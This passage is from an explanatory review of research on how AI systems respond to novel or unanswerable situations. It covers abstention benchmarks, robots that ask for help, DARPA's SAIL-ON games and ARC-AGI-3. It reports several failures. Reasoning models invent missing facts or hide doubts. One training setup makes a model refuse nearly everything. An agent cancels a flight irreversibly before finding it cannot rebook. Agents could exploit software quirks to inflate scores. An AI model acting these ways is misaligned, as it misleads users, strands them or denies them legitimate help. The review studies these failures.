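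*Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, lists CIFAR-100 among the "near" out-of-distribution sets and house numbers among the "far" ones. This fits Fang and colleagues' theorems, in which detection becomes learnable when there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The near kind is probably more important in practice, since a mower, for example, is more likely to encounter seedlings than house numbers. These networks date from 2018, so the percentages are out of date, but any detector with a threshold still has to trade false alarms against misses.

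### Language models that should decline

A question with no available answer is novel for a system that relies on questions having one, even if every word is familiar. For example, a dog owner might say that the vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and ask how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The system should ask for the weight. Researchers call this abstention, which covers saying "I don't know", pointing out what is missing and asking for clarification.

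*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary detail. The researchers made some of the last group by deleting the background facts from mathematics and science problems. They tested 20 language models and used another model to judge whether each response was an abstention. The judge was right in 88% of the cases that people checked.

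Results ranged from near-perfect abstention on one set of questions without known answers to almost none on a medical set. Model size made hardly any difference, even between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models that write out long reasoning before they answer with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained on.

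The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and sometimes the model invented the missing fact. Giving one model more time to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is a training reward that favours definite answers. A system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) that described when not to answer increased abstention, with little increase in unnecessary refusals.

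These models are now old, but later work found the same pattern in newer ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary and reasoning versions of six small and medium-sized models. The reasoning versions' performance on abstention lagged further behind their performance on answering. All of them also recognized unanswerable questions less reliably than people did in an experiment with 83 participants.

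The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, so the main problem was that they kept going. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that such models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't state this in their answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained several small models with a reward that penalizes reasoning after the model has determined whether information is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. This suggests that the choice of reward causes the problem and that developers can fix at least part of it.

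### How often to decline, and when

Most tests of language models give no points for declining to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a random guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. An obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tried this in training, with a small language model and school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is better than declining when λ is below p/(1 − p). Before this training, the model was right about 70% of the time, so the break-even penalty was 2.34. After training with a quarter of the break-even penalty, the model declined 1% to 3% of new problems. After training with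 four times the break-even penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

With the high penalty, the model learned to decline nearly every problem, rather than only those it couldn't reliably solve. This was a short training run on one small model, but it shows why a higher abstention rate isn't evidence of better judgement.

The leading models of late 2026 differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge, and its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is more than two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions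 it didn't get right, and its net score was 54, which works out to about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini would therefore be the safer model where a wrong answer could do serious harm, even though it got fewer questions right.

A model can also get a low error rate by declining indiscriminately. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests for this by asking eight current models the same multiple-choice questions twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. Some abstentions may be reasonable even when the right answer is present, since a model may be unable to identify it. Still, the models differed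 far more in how often they generally declined than in how much more they declined when the right answer was missing.

A single confidence threshold probably can't determine when a model should stop or ask. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that detecting uncertain answers and detecting unanswerable questions require different signals. A model can assign high confidence to its answer even when the question rests on a false premise.

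### Robots that ask when several actions are plausible

An agent that meets something unfamiliar can ask someone for help instead of stopping. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a user tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it.

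The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence, and KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the model gives 45% to the plastic bowl and 40% to the metal one. Both options remain, so the robot asks.

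The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example situations, labelled the correct step in each, and recorded the model's confidence in that step. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method ranks these 400 confidences from highest to lowest and sets the threshold at the 341st. The correct step should then be among the remaining options in at least 85% of new situations. Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly lower, in case the 400 examples were unrepresentative by chance.

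The guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are poor, because a worse model just leaves more options and asks more questions. It did cost a lot of questions:

| Task | Success without help | Success with KnowNo | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food on a table | 38% | 74% | 92% |
| Handling objects in an office kitchen | 51% | 76% | 67% |

A simpler rule that added up confidences until they reached a set total had about the same success but led to still more questions, in 100% and 81% of trials.

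The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the robot perceives the objects correctly, and that it can carry out the step it chooses. It also assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the 400 examples. KnowNo is therefore good evidence that a robot can handle familiar kinds of ambiguity, but the guarantee no longer holds if the kitchen differs from the examples in an important way.

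Without such a system, planners seldom abstain. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave models photographs of scenes and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model abstained on 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, abstained on 16.5%. Better prompting raised the Gemini model's rate to as much as 93.6%. The test included only instructions that called for abstention, so it didn't measure how many reasonable instructions the model would refuse with better prompting.

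### An agent that calls on a mentor

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested asking for help in conditions that actually differed from training. Their agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers let the agent ask a mentor, a second agent trained on the new levels, to choose its next move.

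In the first version, the agent asked for help whenever it was unusually uncertain about its next move. Trinh and colleagues measured its uncertainty at every step of familiar levels and used percentiles as thresholds. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent would ask at the least certain 20% of familiar steps. Over 1,000 test levels, the agent always did better with help than without it, even when it rarely asked. But an agent that asked equally often at random moments did clearly better than the one that asked when uncertain.

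The agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it passed the coin itself. Its uncertainty crossed a given threshold at 20% of familiar steps and at about 20% of steps in the new levels, so overall it was hardly more uncertain in the new levels.

A separate anomaly detector did better when it worked from the agent's internal representation of the scene, but it only matched asking at random. To see how well a program could decide when to ask, the researchers trained two on the test levels. The program that saw the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation asked mainly near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent didn't represent the coin at all. It could succeed during training by running right,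 without representing the coin. A detector that relies on such a representation can't detect that the coin has moved.

This experiment measures success at each rate of asking but doesn't penalize questions. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) followed it with a benchmark in several simulated settings where calls to an expert are penalized. The agent has no contact with the expert during training and must decide when to hand over control in a changed environment.

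### Noticing without responding well

Even a system that recognizes a problem can respond too late. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave software agents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated computer environments. One task in each pair is sound, and the other differs in a single detail that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. How well a model carried out tasks was largely unrelated to whether it refused or asked when it should.

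Some agents noticed the problem only after taking a step they could not undo. In one case, the user wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and then correctly reports that it can't complete the request. A test based only on the final message could count this as a proper abstention, even though the user now has no flight. Liu and colleagues avoided this mistake by also checking which actions the agent had taken.

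Whether a model stops also depends on the kind of problem it meets. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that models that work with images and text abstain when evidence is absent, but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. Other agents recognize that their environment has changed but still follow their old plan.

Most of these experiments also make the right response easier than it would be in real use. The designers decide beforehand which cases call for stopping or asking, and stopping has no consequence beyond the unfinished task. The mentor in CoinRun and the person helping KnowNo are always available, and KnowNo's guarantee depends on that person being right. A driverless car can ask remote staff for advice, but it still has to act safely in traffic until they answer.

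## Benchmarks that change the rules partway through

When the world changes permanently, an agent has to adapt, because stopping or asking for help isn't enough. A Monopoly player who finds that the rents have doubled, for example, has to work out the new rules and adjust, or lose. Open-world learning is research on agents that must detect, characterize and adapt to unannounced changes in their world. Much of its evidence comes from SAIL-ON, a completed programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page, the agency started the programme because AI systems adapt badly to conditions that troops often face, such as an adversary's surprise moves or unfamiliar terrain.

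### The programme and its protocol

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), also treats novelty as a violated assumption about agents, the environment or their interactions.

Early evaluations used three categories of change. A class change adds a new kind of thing, such as an unfamiliar type of block. An attribute change alters a property of something familiar, such as its colour or price. A representation change alters how the game presents its world, for example by turning the picture upside down. The teams later moved to eight categories, which *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

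An agent trains only on the ordinary game. Each trial starts with some ordinary games, then the evaluators introduce one change without warning and keep it in place for the rest of the trial. The agent may learn as it plays, but it can't go offline to retrain. After each game, it reports a probability that the world has changed. The evaluators reset the agent after each trial, so nothing it learned carries over.

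In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues proposed measures for this protocol and tried them on Angry Birds, a video game in which the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs sheltering behind blocks.

Suppose an agent plays 30 levels, and from level 11 onwards the slingshot launches birds much harder. The agent's reported probability of a change stays below 50% through level 13, jumps to 80% at level 14 and remains high. With a threshold of 50%, this counts as a correct detection with a delay of three levels, because the agent missed the change on levels 11, 12 and 13. If its estimate had crossed the threshold on level 8, the whole trial would have counted as a false alarm, even if the agent had been right about every level from 11 onwards.

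To measure recovery, the evaluators also need a baseline agent, a good player of the ordinary game that makes no attempt to adapt. Each measure divides the adaptive agent's score by the sum of that score and a comparison score, so 0.5 means that the two are equal. In this invented trial, the average scores per level might be:

| Comparison | Agent's score | Comparison score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
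| Agent after the change, baseline before it | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.33 |
| Agent and baseline, both on the last five levels | 30,000 | 10,000 | 0.75 |
| Agent on the last five levels, agent on the first five changed levels | 30,000 | 15,000 | 0.67 |

The 0.33 may be low because the change made high scores harder to get, not because the agent failed. By the end, the agent did three times as well as the unprepared player on the same changed levels, and twice as well as it had at first. The evaluators then average each measure over many trials.

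Pinto and colleagues preferred these measures to ordinary accuracy, which is how often the agent correctly judges whether a level has changed. One of their agents was 93% accurate on one change, although it raised a false alarm in 16% of the trials.

### Monopoly with new house rules

The programme's test environments included Monopoly, Angry Birds, CartPole and Polycraft, which is based on the building game Minecraft. For Monopoly, the evaluators built a simulator called GNOME that can alter the game without telling the agents. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the simulator and some of the changes it can make.

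In Monopoly, players buy properties and charge each other rent. They can build houses, which raise the rent steeply, only after acquiring every property of one colour. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties on the US board, are the only dark blue ones. If GNOME turns Boardwalk lime green, a colour no other property has, the owner of either property can build on it at once. A player who understands the game would rush to buy either. If GNOME turns both lime green, the board has changed more, but the strategy stays the same.

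Agents without any means of adapting sometimes failed in odd ways. One change made every coloured property green except Boardwalk and Park Place. Two different players often bought one each, and then neither would sell to the other. Since everyone collects $200 per lap, nobody went bankrupt and the game could go on forever. This is a very mild form of failing while acting, because the agents kept making legal moves that no longer brought the game closer to an end.

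*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent that did much better. At each turn, it estimates how much money each possible move would bring in, using the current prices, rents and dice probabilities. It keeps checking those numbers against what happens in the game. If a rent changes, the agent uses the new rent in its estimates and adjusts its choices.

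An independent team tested the agent against three baseline players in trials of 100 games with hidden changes. In the table, "detection" means the agent noticed the change and had raised no false alarm before it.

| Change | Detected | Games won | Best competitor's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40.0% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 46.7% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
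| Class, hard | 48.0% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52.0% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 32.0% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32.0% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

Hard class changes lowered the agent's performance by far the most. The adaptation gap (the success rate on the familiar task minus the success rate after the hidden change) was 47.6 percentage points. Four equally good players would each win 25% of the games, so the agent lost nearly all of its advantage. The evaluators kept the changes secret, but the design suggests that the agent could update any number it already tracked, while its estimate may have had no place for a new kind of object or action.

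Detection was a poor guide to performance. The agent detected only 32% of the hard representation changes, such as properties in a different order on the board, yet it won more games after them than before. Boult and colleagues would call this managed novelty. The agent detected the hard class changes more often but played very badly after them.

Other teams tried to build agents that could learn new rules. In *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021) combined a neural network with an explicit record of the rules. When the game departs from the record, the agent searches for a small edit to the record that would have predicted what happened, such as dropping a condition or adding a rule. It then plays imaginary games under the edited rules and retrains its network on them, so it can practise without playing more real games.

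In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023), Thai, Shen and colleagues used logical rules to recognize new actions. If another player does something that isn't on the agent's list of actions, or if an action fails even though all its known conditions are met, the agent infers that the rules have changed. In third-party tests, the agent detected and adapted to changes at high rates, including changes to what players could do. So the weakness with new actions seems fixable, although the designers had to decide in advance how to represent an action.

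These results are only partly about learned systems. Two of the first three teams that GNOME's developers evaluated used planning or probabilistic reasoning instead of reinforcement learning. Most of the agents also date from around 2021, so the results are weak evidence about current language models. Later benchmarks test language models on similar problems, using games without instructions (ARC-AGI-3) and hidden changes to software tasks.

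### Angry Birds with hidden changes

In 2021, six teams entered a novelty track at the annual Angry Birds AI competition. Xue, Pinto and colleagues, in *Science Birds Novelty*, report six hidden changes, two in each category:

- The class changes were an egg-shaped object that cost 10,000 points when hit, and a new bird that could slide along the ground.
- The attribute changes were red pigs and a more forceful launch for red birds.
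- The representation changes turned the game upside down, so that agents had to shoot downwards, or swapped the colours on the screen.

Each trial had up to ten ordinary games followed by 40 changed ones. An agent earned points for a game only if it destroyed all the pigs. The table gives total scores in millions. The delay in the table includes the game in which the agent detected the change.

| Agent | Correct detections | Delay in games | Class score | Attribute score | Representation score |
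|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.2 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.1 | 24.1 | 9.7 | 7.4 |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.9 | 19.0 | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1.0 | 25.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.5 | 17.7 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Shiro | 5% | 1.0 | 13.2 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

BamBirds, which won the ordinary competition in 2019, detected almost none of the changes but had the highest score after the class changes. Apparently an agent can do well after class changes by shooting at pigs as usual. After the other changes, BamBirds scored less than half as much as CIMARRON. OpenMIND, which won the award for detection, came fifth on total score.

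All six Angry Birds agents scored lowest after representation changes, which had hardly affected the Monopoly agent. The Angry Birds levels differed between categories, so their raw scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, it makes sense that turning the picture upside down would affect an agent that aims a slingshot more than moving a property would affect one that reads a list of rents. The most harmful category therefore seems to depend on the agent and the game.

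Pinto and colleagues' own experiment compared two adaptive agents, A and B, over 18 changes. A detected one harmful change in 84% of trials, after about nine levels, but then scored zero. B detected the same change in every trial, about as quickly, and by the end was scoring roughly three times as much as the unprepared agents, though still far less than those agents usually scored on ordinary levels. Detecting a change is therefore a separate skill from coping with it, as the AgentAbstain tests of software agents also showed.

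Pinto and colleagues report recovery in eight cases, but in only one did the agent show the harder skill of getting better through experience of the new world, improving clearly from the first changed levels to the last. In the other cases, the agent mostly coped from the start or didn't cope at all.

In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, a 2024 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues set a still higher standard. They distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong open-world learning, and argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that, like an immune system, it would adapt quickly to harmful events and get better at handling them. The SAIL-ON protocol can't test for this across different changes, because at the end of each trial it erases everything the agent has learned.

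### Fixed strategies and unnoticed improvements

Testing agents that can't adapt shows how much damage a change does by itself. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) tested fixed strategies in two-player poker and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In any single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

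Thirty Prisoner's Dilemma strategies played against each other under 20 altered sets of payoffs, and ten poker strategies did the same under five altered sets of rules. Some of the new payoffs left the incentives intact and others reversed them. The poker changes included letting a straight beat a flush and restricting how players could bet.

The disruption caused by a rule change is the average absolute difference between each pair of strategies' results before and after it. If a strategy's share of wins against a certain opponent falls from 70% to 40%, the difference for that pair is 0.30. Some well-known Prisoner's Dilemma strategies held up surprisingly well, while some poker strategies did worse after rule changes that looked harmless. Certain changes also made results more even where a few strategies had dominated.

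So a fixed strategy isn't necessarily brittle. But every win in these tournaments is another player's loss, so the average win rate stays at one half even when the rules change. The study can therefore show which strategies do better or worse relative to the others, but not whether they all play badly after the change.

Changes can also make a task easier, and an agent may never find out. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, tested agents in small grid worlds where they had to reach a goal. After one change, the blue key opened the door instead of the yellow one. After another, lava that used to end the game was safe to cross, which created a shortcut. The agents couldn't see either change and had to discover it by acting.

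Balloch compared three agents. PPO learns directly from trial and error. Dreamer also trains a neural network to predict its world and practises in those predictions. WorldCloner also practises in predictions, but makes them with explicit rules it has learned.

After the key change, Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO. When the lava became safe, WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and Dreamer never found the shortcut. When harmless lava became harmful, Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted equally fast, while PPO never returned to the best possible performance. These results are averages over only three runs, so the exact order may not be reliable.

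The difference between good and bad surprises probably applies more generally. An agent whose key stops working gets immediate evidence of the change because its score collapses. An agent that has learned to avoid lava keeps getting its usual score after the lava becomes safe, so it has no reason to step on it again. In a separate test of exploration methods, which make an agent try unfamiliar actions, some methods led the agent to the shortcut across the lava and others never did. Such exploration is harmful if the lava is still dangerous.

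### Camera traps in the Serengeti

Photographs of wild animals provide less artificial surprises. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, presents Novel-SS, a benchmark of 163,560 images from motion-triggered cameras in Serengeti National Park in Tanzania. A system has to identify the species in each image, count the animals and say what they are doing. The training images all show a single known species, such as zebras, engaged in one known activity, in daylight. Five kinds of novelty then occur in separate trials:

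- new species, such as baboons, cheetahs and ostriches
- known species appearing together
- new activities, namely eating and resting
- known activities occurring together
- new conditions, namely night, dawn or dusk, fog and snow

The combinations are interesting because each animal in them is familiar. During training, a system can safely assume that all the animals in a picture belong to one species, and when unsure which species it is, decide by majority vote among them. That assumption fails when a picture shows a zebra next to a wildebeest.

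A trial starts with 500 ordinary images, continues with 1,500 that may include novelty, and ends with a test on 1,000 more. During the middle phase, the system may ask for the correct labels of up to half the images (750). Tematelewo compared a system that detects novelty, asks for labels and retrains with an otherwise identical one that ignores novelty.

The unaware system did well on ordinary images but poorly on most of the new ones. The aware system was usually only a little better. Its largest gain was on new images that showed known species together, where its average counting error fell from 7.6 animals to 2.5. On images with new species, its score for recognizing which species were present rose only from 0.05 to 0.07 out of 1, even though it had received 720 labels. It failed completely on the rarer new species and activities.

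It also raised a false alarm in the trial without any novelty. It then requested 570 labels and retrained, after which its score for recognizing activities was 0.88, compared with 0.95 for the system that had done nothing. When known activities occurred together, it failed to raise any alarm. Perfect detection would have raised its score on those images only from 0.70 to 0.74, and the bigger problem was learning from the labels.

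These systems date from 2024, and current vision models can recognize baboons, so Novel-SS is more useful as evidence of how hard it is for a system to learn something new while in use than of which animals computers can recognize.

### Is designed novelty genuine?

One might object that none of this is real novelty, because a programmer thought of every change and coded it, while real surprises are the ones nobody thought of. DARPA made a related complaint in its call for proposals, criticizing researchers for testing their systems on novelty they had created themselves. These researchers could easily, even without meaning to, build a system that handled exactly the changes they had in mind.

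DARPA had some teams create the changes, others build the agents, and a separate government team check the results. GNOME's developers kept secret the generator they used for evaluations, which contained about 45 to 50 changes, and published only a sample generator for practice. They released a few of the hidden changes from time to time and tested the agents on the rest in the next round.

This prevents a team from preparing for a particular change, but the team can still prepare for a kind of change. The builders knew the game and knew that each trial contained at most one change, which would last. According to *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023), the programme also had shared definitions of which changes were allowed in each category. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent did well partly because its builders had correctly guessed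 that rents and dice might change.

A programmer's change can violate a system's assumptions just as an earthquake can, so it matters less than the objection suggests that people designed the changes in these benchmarks. A better criticism is that nobody knows how closely these changes resemble the ones that systems meet in ordinary use, or how often each kind occurs there.

The real world contains far more novelty than any benchmark, but most of it is trivial. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives the example of a missile that flies 51 km when the agent's model has a maximum of 50 km. Benchmark designers prefer changes that matter. In *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023), people invent changes to Monopoly and the researchers grade each change by how strongly it affects a baseline agent. Selecting changes this way makes the test informative, but it also makes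 the results a poor estimate of how often a system would fail in use. The 47.6-point gap in Monopoly shows that such a collapse is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

Novel-SS is somewhat better in this respect, since its baboon images show real animals that walked past the cameras. But the researchers chose which species to leave out of training, and they made the fog and snow by digitally altering ordinary pictures.

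### Which responses the scores reveal

Scores on these benchmarks drop when an agent acts and fails, but they mostly don't show whether an agent fails safely. An Angry Birds agent gets credit for reporting a change, but if it then refuses to shoot, it scores zero, the same as an agent that shoots wildly. Novel-SS comes closest to rewarding caution because it lets the system ask for labels, but it has no dangerous action for the system to avoid while it waits.

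A recovered score can be evidence that an agent improvised, but it may also mean that the old strategy still works. The score also can't show whether the agent stayed within the limits its users intended. Kejriwal and Thomas say their evaluations depend on good faith, because an agent could in principle detect a change from a quirk of the software instead of from the game. They expect teams not to do this deliberately, but if an agent found such a shortcut by itself, the score alone would not reveal it.

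Goal misgeneralization is the hardest failure to identify. Xue and colleagues point out that their software could change the goal of Angry Birds from killing pigs to destroying wooden blocks. An agent that kept killing pigs with perfect aim might then score as badly as one that couldn't hit anything. Evaluators would have to look at where the birds landed to tell the two agents apart.

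## Language models in games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts the player in an unfamiliar game without explaining the rules or the goal. The player has to find out by playing what the buttons do and what counts as winning. The agents in the rule-changing games had practised the ordinary version first, so their old strategies might still have worked after the change. Players of ARC-AGI-3 have no old strategy to fall back on, so a high score is better evidence of improvising than a recovered score in Monopoly. The best language models went from almost complete failure to a perfect score in eight months, though people disagree about how much of the improvement is due to the models.

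### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) set up its own studio to make the games in *ARC-AGI-3* by hand. Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, sees what changes, and moves again. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The developers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The model is told that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to give its next move.

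The foundation published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration. It keeps the rest hidden, with 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder and, by design, work differently from the public ones, so tuning a system to the public games should help little.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. This is why it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

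The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a human baseline. Suppose five testers finish a level, in 8, 9, 10, 14 and 30 actions. The baseline is the middle result, 10. The level score is the baseline divided by the model's number of actions, squared:

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

A model that also needs 10 actions gets 100%. One that needs 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that needs 50 gets 4%. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline, so blindly trying everything seldom works. A model that beats the baseline gets slightly more than 100% for the level, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%.

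Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up one fifteenth of the score and the last a third, so a model that plays the first level perfectly and then gets stuck scores 6.7%. A model would average about 0.5% over 55 such games if it played the first level perfectly in four of them and scored nothing otherwise.

### From below 1% to a perfect score

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%, which was roughly the state of the art. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

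Later results depend heavily on the harness, the software around a language model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry notes from one move to the next but discards the private reasoning behind them. In September, the foundation also started reporting results from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting off the beginning.

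ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results for that model. For the later models in the table, the higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100.00%. Their standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. All of these scores are for hidden games.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
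| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller and cheaper models still mostly fail. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. The old claim that programs fail outside their domain therefore fairly describes many models in use now, at least in these games, but no longer the best ones.

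The competition is for systems that run offline, with open code and limited computing power. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% in the results of 4 December. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. Tufa Labs also came first in a preview in the summer of 2025, which had only three hidden games. It scored 12.58%, using a network that predicted which actions would change the picture. Competitors build their systems for these games, so the scores partly measure the builders' understanding of the task.

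### How earlier models lost

Recordings of the games show what went wrong, which a low score doesn't. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two models from the spring, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the hidden games. The analysts wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common failures.

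In the most frequent failure, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Opus 4.7 found the action that turns the container by its fourth move and the action that applies the paint by its sixth, but it never combined them into a plan and scored zero.

The second failure was misleading analogy. The models mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many others because something on the screen looked similar, then wasted moves testing those games' rules. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The models made plenty of the analogies that Lenat and Feigenbaum thought programs needed, but were bad at dropping the wrong ones.

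In the third, Opus 4.7 won the first level of a game without understanding it. It finished in 37 actions, using the theory that a click teleports the character. The theory was wrong but worked well enough to complete that level. It failed on the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing them, and the model never recovered.

Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was false, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In a game based on mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then went back to considering whether the game was Frogger. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker because it didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so the analysts had to use a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking.

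In all of these failures, the models kept pressing buttons, sometimes with great confidence, after their understanding of the game had stopped matching what happened on the screen.

### Astra's models of the games

Unlike the earlier models, GPT-6 Astra wrote a compact description of the game as it played, using a shorthand it invented. Its notes record where the objects are, what each control does and which steps come next. One plan in ARC Prize's examples reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

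In a more elaborate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote software for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for patrols that moved, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what it saw. These programs served as a record of the game's rules. Peng and colleagues had to build such a record into their Monopoly agent, but Astra worked out for itself what to record about each new game.

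With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes those who gave up. The leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the mechanics. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing much more trial and error than people to solve games.

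However, the count covers only moves in the game, not a model's reasoning between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

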